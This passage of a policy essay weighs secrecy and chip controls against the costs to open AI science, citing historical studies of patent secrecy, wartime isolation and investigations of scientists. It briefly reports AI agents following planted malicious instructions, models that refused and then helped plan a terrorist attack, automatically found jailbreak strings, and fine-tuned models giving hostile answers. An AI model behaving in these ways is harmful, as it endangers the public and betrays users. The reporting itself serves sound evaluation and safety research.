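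Tight control of chips could also arguably replace some secrecy. A stolen recipe for a very large model is useless to a criminal group that can't get the chips, so a government that controls chips tightly might not need to worry about the recipe reaching small groups. The money and political effort needed to impose strict secrecy on every company could then go to chip inspectors in Malaysia instead. But chip controls don't help where compute hardly matters. Researchers needed no more than 20 chip-hours to retrain a protein model on the viral data its developers had removed. No limit on chips would prevent that, and only control of the data might.

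Chip controls could even speed up the spread of insights. Barnett points out that a shortage of compute gives researchers a reason to look for methods that use less of it. Of the 17 innovations he counted for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek published its methods, so others who are short of chips can now use them. If the shortage encouraged DeepSeek to find these methods, American export controls helped to produce some of the knowledge that makes the controls less effective. This can't be tested directly, and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to cut its costs anyway.

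Which argument is stronger depends on the opponent. A large state has enough chips to use almost any insight it obtains, so secrecy and chip controls each limit it in a way the other does not. Effective chip controls make most secrets about large-scale training useless to a small group. The group's best chance is a technique that does not need a large cluster, so a government that relies on chip controls has the most reason to guard such techniques.

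AI systems that do research could make controls on know-how and controls on chips depend more on each other. Human researchers need chips only to test ideas, but AI researchers also need them to run. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers, so limiting its chips would also limit how fast it could rediscover a secret. But if a method that halved the computing power needed to run those systems leaked, the rival could run twice as many, and it would also need less computing power for training.

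## What the barriers cost open science

Most of these policies keep knowledge from a rival by keeping it from everyone outside a small group, including scientists who have no part in the rivalry. Nobody has a good measure of how much this harms AI research, because much of the harm is work that outsiders never got to do. Researchers have measured similar harm in three other cases: when the US government kept inventions secret, when war split scientists into hostile camps, and when officials investigated scientists for their foreign ties.

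### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this abrupt end to estimate how the secrecy affected later invention.

A patent application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Officials had picked the most important inventions to keep secret, so Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones. He compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and filing year, then looked at how the difference changed between early and late filings. Among owners with no government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later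 patent than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered and left public showed no such pattern.

The loss to other inventors was mostly a delay. The long-hidden patents drew fewer citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. But companies with the largest share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for companies with few earlier patents and no government contracts. Gross can't be sure whether they stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. He leans toward the first explanation, because he would expect a switch to trade secrets to show up more in large companies.

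Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Almost none of the chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents turned up in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. By 1949 there was no significant difference between how often those terms and other new ones appeared there.

Gross provides good evidence that the policy kept inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. Until 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than comparable new words, and then their use jumped. This evidence doesn't show whether spies obtained the inventions, because spies don't publish what they steal.

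### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a more complete break in scientific exchange. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before 1914 and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

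The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar research didn't fall unusually, so scientists probably didn't know about the new work rather than refused to cite it.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on research at home. Before the war, for example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the other camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Scientists in fields like biochemistry also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

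Scientists who relied on the enemy's top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on its top 3%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost five to fifteen times as much output as the less productive half.

War disrupts science in many ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for different trends in each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. The affected scientists also didn't die at higher rates. The study can't separate the loss of journals from the loss of conferences and personal contact, so the estimated fall of a third reflects near-total isolation.

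### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the NIH began investigating researchers it funded for undisclosed foreign ties, and the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against the theft of American technology. According to Physics World, prosecutors brought more than twenty cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries. The department closed the program in early 2022.

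In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with other foreign countries, especially when the researchers took citations into account. According to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of the study, both countries also published less in the most affected fields in 2019 and 2020, compared with the rest of the world. Scientists told interviewers that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and that this had cut them off from talented people and laboratories. The results for the later years are harder to interpret because the pandemic made work with China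 especially difficult.

Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire*, tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations on more than 200 million papers. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to SCCEI. Of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in America who answered the team's survey, 61% had considered leaving and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) adds that 72% felt unsafe, and that 86% found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier. Frightened people may have been more likely to reply, and some departures may reflect China's heavy recruiting at the time. Still, these effects came without any rule against publishing.

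### How far the findings apply to AI

The inventors in Gross's study expected to disclose their work in patents, but leading AI companies already withhold their best training methods. Most of the new loss from a secrecy law would therefore come from silencing universities and companies that release open models. Gross suggests that established companies may gain from compulsory secrecy, because it keeps competitors from building on their work. If a government consulted only the largest AI companies about such a law, it would hear from those the law would harm least.

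The First World War study is more relevant to the secrecy that companies already practice. A few companies do much of the best AI work, and university researchers rely on it much as American biochemists relied on German research. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back strategic papers for six months, which is longer than the delay of about 150 days in the German chemistry journal's arrival at Harvard in 1919. But researchers outside the companies can use the companies' products and read DeepSeek's papers, so they are less isolated than the biochemists were and probably lose less than a third of their output.

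The findings about investigations apply most directly to AI, because so many AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. The most established researchers may react less than others, because most of those in the Carnegie sample were still at American institutions after the China Initiative ended.

### Replication and safety research

Other researchers can correct a wrong result only if they know what the first team did. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules implying that most of a growing compute budget should go to a bigger model. Two years later DeepMind researchers tested this and found that the training data should grow about as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute. If OpenAI had kept its rules secret, it might have followed them for longer.

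Researchers also checked DeepSeek's R1 paper, which described an "aha moment" in training when the model seemed to learn to stop and reconsider its answers. Within weeks, a team at Sea AI Lab in Singapore reported the same kind of behavior in models that had not had this training. Researchers outside OpenAI could not run that test on o1.

Access to a model matters as well as knowledge of its method. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. After complaints it kept access open for researchers, but this was at the company's discretion.

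Safety research often needs both a leading model and access to its weights. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code through OpenAI's paid service for customizing models. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. They saw a weaker effect in open models. Outsiders could find the effect in GPT-4o but couldn't look inside the model for the cause, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. A few months later, OpenAI's own researchers examined GPT-4o and identified internal patterns that seemed to drive the behavior.

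### Checking what companies claim

People harmed by a hidden system may not be able to prove the harm, or even know about it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes courts that denied defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them. It also describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook's advertising tools let employers show job ads only to men. The complainants' lawyer said it was hard to find victims because users can't know which ads they aren't seeing.

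Government testers could check such claims without revealing the company's methods. In the United States this is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Anyone choosing a model could use that result, and publishing it did not show anyone how to train one.

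The center has since stopped publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials told it to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out the executive order on access to advanced models. The halt was still in place in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the center had no permanent leader, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

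The center still tests models, so the government has lost less than the public has. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by the American center. The British institute has six to eight times the funding, depending on the account, which probably explains part of the difference.

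Another public body, the Government Accountability Office, did publish its results. The office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026. All four at first refused to help plan a terrorist attack but then helped in less than 12 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*. The companies replied that they had improved security since the tests. The public can't easily verify this because safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out.

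### New researchers and poorer countries

Students learn methods from publications and tacit skill from people who already have it. If the best methods and the largest training runs stay inside companies, a doctoral student may spend a year solving a problem that a company solved long ago, which teaches the student something but doesn't advance the field.

Restrictions on people also reduce the number of students. A working paper by Britta Glennon and three co-authors, reported in Fortune (2024), found that Chinese graduate students became about 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral program as tensions rose. Some went to other English-speaking countries instead, so the loss to the United States is larger than the loss to science.

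Poorer countries depend heavily on what others release, because few of their institutions can pay for a large training run. Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit that works in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a Swahili model to help answer expectant mothers' questions. Published techniques such as LoRA, which adapts a large model by training a small set of extra weights, let such groups work with a few chips. Papers on training enormous models from scratch help them much less, so a rule that hid only those papers would do them little direct harm, while limits on open weights would hurt them more.

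A rivalry between two powers may also harm other countries less than it harms the rivals. Iaria and colleagues found that neutral countries' papers stayed about as similar to foreign research during the war and boycott as before. But these were mostly prosperous European countries with good universities, and they benefited because both sides kept publishing. Countries without strong AI research of their own would be worse off if the United States and China both stopped publishing.

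### Can secrecy stay narrow?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a government needs to hide only a few dangerous results. The wartime patent program gives this some support. Patent examiners forwarded only applications that seemed relevant to defense, and reviewers then imposed secrecy on between a quarter and two-fifths of those. The companies that changed direction were mostly those with the highest share of secret applications.

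Any one of four agencies could have a secrecy order imposed, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. Gross quotes a 1945 account of a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place. Without the mass release at the end of the war, many inventions would probably have stayed secret longer. An AI secrecy rule would have no comparable end point, so it would need expiry dates that officials couldn't routinely extend.

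A narrow rule can also do a lot of harm if it covers the most useful work. In the First World War, losing access to the top 1% of papers did the most damage. Few scientists need measurements of how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, so restricting those measurements affects a small group. But a technique that halves the compute for training is useful to almost everyone who trains models, so hiding the one paper that describes it would be a much bigger loss.

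### Vetted access in place of publication

Another reply is that trusted outsiders could see secret material without anyone publishing it. The best evidence also comes from Gross, who found no detectable drop in later citations to the patents of government research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers. That permission may have prevented a drop, but contractors also differed from other companies in having a government customer and closer contact with other wartime researchers.

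In AI, vetted access depends on the companies' consent. The Associated Press notes that they can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. A bill introduced on 10 November 2026 would change this for one government reviewer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain advanced models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. Customers and other scientists would learn little from these reviews unless the agency published its findings.

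Vetted access also reduces the number of people looking for flaws. Suppose 2,000 outside researchers can study a published method, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a given month. The chance that at least one finds it is 86%. If the company instead admits 50 vetted researchers, each needs about a 4% chance to match that, forty times higher. Deep access could plausibly make that much difference for some flaws, such as those visible only in the weights. For others, a large and varied group will do better.

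Vetted researchers can check a safety claim and repeat an experiment, but they can't tell their students how it works. So vetted access replaces some of the checking that open science provides, but very little of the teaching or follow-up research.

### Hidden designs and the price of openness

Openness can also do harm. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an automatic way to find strings of text that make chatbots obey harmful requests. They developed the strings on open models, but the strings often worked on closed ones too, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Publication alerted the companies to the weakness, along with anyone who wanted to exploit it. Publishing can also hurt the scientist who publishes. Willison quotes Terence Tao's worry that AI users are using up good open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians can replace them, which would leave fewer for others to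 work on.

This dispute is oldest in computer security. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns its design, so long as the key stays secret. The standards body behind TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and power companies use in many countries, ignored his advice and kept the encryption algorithms secret from the 1990s. In 2023 three Dutch researchers, who had extracted the algorithms from a radio, reported that one of them shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can crack in about a minute. Users had relied on that algorithm for more than two decades. The standards body then decided to publish the algorithms.

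Open designs can go unexamined as well. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, but a serious flaw called Heartbleed remained there for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Secret designs can be good if the owner pays enough skilled people to attack them, as the National Security Agency does with its own ciphers.

Kerckhoffs's rule applies most clearly to AI safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests. Attackers can probe these through the product whether or not the company explains them, so hiding the design mostly hinders people who would report a weakness. A flaw in a secret training recipe could make every model trained with it less safe, and only the company's own staff could find the cause. They would need time to look and freedom to report what they found. One DeepMind employee alleged that the company blocks unflattering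 papers, and if that is true, it is doubtful that its staff have that freedom.
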